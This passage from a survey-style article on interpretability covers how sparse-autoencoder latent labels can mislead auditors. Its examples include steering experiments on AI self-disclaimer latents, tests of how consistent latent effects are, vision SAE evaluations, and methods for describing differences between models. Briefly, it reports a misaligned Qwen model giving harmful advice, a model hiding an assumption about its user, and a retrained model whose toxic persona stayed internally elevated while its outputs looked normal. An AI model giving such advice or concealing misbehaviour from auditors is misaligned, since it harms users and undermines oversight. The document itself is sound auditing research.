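The latents were selected by their response to English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage, so the measured gap between them and Serbian is probably too large. The selection doesn't favour either Serbian script, yet at layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of text most common in training data.

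Readers can't tell this from the label. An auditor who uses a "violent content" latent to compare two models on Serbian prompts could miss a change that would be obvious in English. The model may still represent the content through another latent, as Karne notes, but the auditor wouldn't know which one.

Free-form descriptions have a similar problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders make false claims at a measurable rate, which doesn't fall with more training. It also reports that claims that recur on neighbouring tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. But reliable claims can be uninformative, like the recurring remarks about genre and format that misled the agent in the tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues.

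### Steering latents labelled as AI self-disclaimers

A label based on top-activating text can be used to predict the effect of steering. If a latent represents disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings", adding it should preserve or increase them and subtracting it should reduce them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by steering two small chat models, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, in both directions at several strengths.

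Qwen answered each of eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, 12 times at every strength. An answer counted as intact if it had a varied vocabulary and repeated no sequence of five words. A strength of 500 is about a third of the typical length of the activation.

| Amount of the latent added | Answers with a disclaimer | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
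| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Adding the latent made disclaimers less common, contrary to what its label suggests. At a strength of +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". However, only 12 of the 96 answers were intact at this strength, and most repeated the same phrases. A standard repetition check flagged none of them because it detects only very short answers and words or characters repeated back to back.

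The Gemma result is cleaner. Subtracting a similar latent at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, so the 61.1% with disclaimers also used "we", although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the disclaimer as giving way to a collective voice.

In Gemma, subtracting the latent reduced disclaimers, as the label would suggest, so the label is incomplete but not wrong. In Qwen, the label suggested the wrong effect, but the model's writing had largely broken down by then. Neither case shows how often labels mislead. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents and found no other coherent switches of this kind, which they attribute to Qwen's narrow range of usable strengths.

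They also repeated the labelling without telling the labeller, a language model, whether the text came from steering. For the four unsteered answers that activated the Qwen latent most, two labellers described introspection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. For twelve steered answers, both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". This description seems to capture the effect of steering better, but the comparison is uneven because half of the prompts for the steered answers concerned recipes, engines and tyres, while the unsteered answers were all introspective. Only the steered set could show that the style carries over to other topics.

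### Whether a latent has a consistent effect

A short label also suggests that the latent does roughly the same thing every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three types of SAE on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Their procedure for each latent was:

1. Take a prompt on which the latent is active and replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction.
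2. Make a second version of the reconstruction without the latent.
3. Run the later layers on both versions and subtract the logits. The result is a list of effects, one for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 prompts and compare the directions of the effects.

The main score is the average of vᵢ·vₖ over all pairs of different prompts, where vᵢ is the effect on prompt i, scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the effects always point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The score can be low even when a latent performs the same operation on every prompt. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word might support "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, and vᵢ·vₖ is then 0 because the effects involve different tokens.

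The researchers examined latents associated with facts about cities and latents associated with operations such as copying, applying a rule and translating. Of 10,632 fact latents with enough data, only 25 (0.2%) had a single consistent direction of effect. Another 19% had some simpler structure, usually effects that varied within a few directions. The operation latents were even less consistent. Of 239 selections (a latent is counted once for each task it serves), three had a single direction and three had effects within a few directions.

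Many operation latents were still important to the model. In one SAE, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average.

These results are a better argument against labelling a latent from one list of promoted tokens than against trying to steer a behaviour. A latent's effect through the later layers can change with the prompt, so a list from one prompt may not describe its effect in another. Scaling every effect to the same length gives tiny effects as much influence as large ones, so some of the inconsistency may not matter in practice. The score also compares exact tokens, so a sarcasm latent that promoted different words in every conversation would score as inconsistent even if it made all the answers sarcastic. More than half of the latents in each group fitted none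 of the patterns the researchers tested for.

### Comparing latents with human annotations

Language models write most labels and usually grade them too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead compares latents with concepts that people had marked in images. It uses SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The annotations cover 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

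For each concept, they looked for up to three latents that together were active on the images with the concept and inactive on the rest. Linear classifiers trained directly on the annotations matched them much better than the latents did, so the vision models contained information that the latents did not isolate.

A match could also come from something that merely accompanies the concept. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of images that differed in one attribute or object, and kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. The score for bird pairs is

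(change in the share of images with an active matched latent when the attribute is added) − (the same change when it is removed).

If the share rises from 20% to 70% when the attribute is added and falls from 80% to 40% when it is removed, the score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9.

Larger dictionaries did not always do better. For one type of SAE on the bird images, matches improved as the dictionary grew up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Nobody knows whether the same holds for language models, whose SAEs can be hundreds of times larger.

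A plausible label can be wrong, as some individual matches show. The four images that most activated the latent for "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. The latents for orange upperparts responded to birds with orange underparts. None of the top four images for purple underparts was correct, probably because the attribute is rare and the SAE had seen too few examples to learn it. Some annotations were also wrong, and a latent for a concept that nobody annotated can't be matched, however clear its meaning.

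### What each kind of list leaves out

A person investigating a behaviour shift may receive a list of latents that changed, latents that contributed to the behaviour, or named concepts whose contributions shifted.

| Result | What the reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed latents | Which features became more or less active | Whether the behaviour depends on them, and changes in how later layers use them |
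| Contributing latents | Which features favoured the bad completion over the good one | Whether the update changed them, and features that became active only during the completion |
| Shift in named concepts | Which familiar concepts gained or lost influence on the text | Concepts without a name in the library, and why earlier layers made a concept strong |

Named concepts, such as those in Steerling's library, are the easiest to read, but they are also easy to over-interpret because the list will contain familiar names even when the relevant concept is absent. Changed latents usually need the most sorting because many reflect format or subject matter. A list of contributing latents is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to suppress the behaviour, especially if each entry includes activating passages and steered answers that let the reader check the label.

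None of these lists covers everything in the activation. If ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the difference between two models is

h′ − h = Σ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ + (ε′ − ε),

and a ranking of latents shows only the sum. Attribution can at least estimate how much is missing. By the same rule as for latents, the contribution of the error is −g·(ε − ε̄), where g is the gradient of the loss and ε̄ is the average error. If all the latents together contribute 1.2 and the error contributes 0.8, then 40% of the estimated effect has no label. This calculation requires the latent activations from the encoder. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use projections of the whole activation instead, so a latent can receive credit for part of the error that happens to point in a similar direction.

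Lists that score latents one at a time also don't show joint effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen latents, labelled philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, while the model answered six prompts, some about everyday tasks. In 7 of 72 answers, the text kept its format but filled with invented codes, such as a tomato soup recipe with the level "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". This happened in 1 of 90 answers when they subtracted only the philosophy latent, at a strength that distorted the activation about as much, and in none of 360 when they subtracted other sets of three latents. The numbers are small, but a reader wouldn't expect this effect from any of the three labels.

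### Describing the outputs instead

A language model can write a readable account of what changed using only the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues compared this output-only method with an SAE-based one. In the output-only method, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence. In the SAE method, Llama 3.3 70B reads all the answers, and the researchers select the latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then relabels these latents and turns them into sentences.

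A language model then judged each sentence on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described difference appears. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the predicted model shows the difference more strongly, so guessing gives 50%. Three language models also rated how abstract each sentence was, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for broad behaviour.

| Description of the changed model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
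|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Outputs only | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Misaligned Qwen presents harmful advice as a simple, confident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Misaligned Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 3.3 |
| New Gemini version organises information in tables | Outputs only | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
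| New Gemini version uses more pipe and hyphen characters | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.3 |

Accuracy averaged above 87% for both methods on the two fine-tuned models. On the two versions of Gemini, it was 63.4% for the output-only method and 72.3% for the SAE method. The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, with averages between 3.8 and 4.3 for the output-only method and between 2.4 and 3.5 for the SAE method. A developer will understand "uses tables" faster than a remark about pipe characters, but the more literal description is easier to check with a simple search.

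The scores have some weaknesses. The perfect accuracy for harmful advice rests on about 17 prompts. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions for both methods and judged them, so the judging could repeat mistakes made in the descriptions. Gemini was also inconsistent when Kempf and colleagues looked into why both methods had missed one model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. It classified only one of two answers as assuming a female user, although both gave nearly identical packing advice. The choice of prompts was a bigger obstacle in that case, since only 57 of the 1,000 were well suited to revealing the assumption.

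Even an accurate description of the outputs doesn't show what caused them inside the model. The misaligned Qwen model gave harmful advice and much shorter answers. The answers may have been too short to include warnings, or one persona may have influenced both length and content. Subtracting a candidate persona latent and checking whether both changes disappear would help distinguish these explanations, but the description doesn't identify a latent to subtract.

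Outputs can also look normal while an internal difference remains. After Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, the misbehaviour almost disappeared, but the toxic persona latent stayed elevated. Someone comparing only the answers would probably have concluded that the model was repaired. Further training experiments could test whether the remaining activation makes the misbehaviour more likely to return, but the outputs alone would give no reason to run them.
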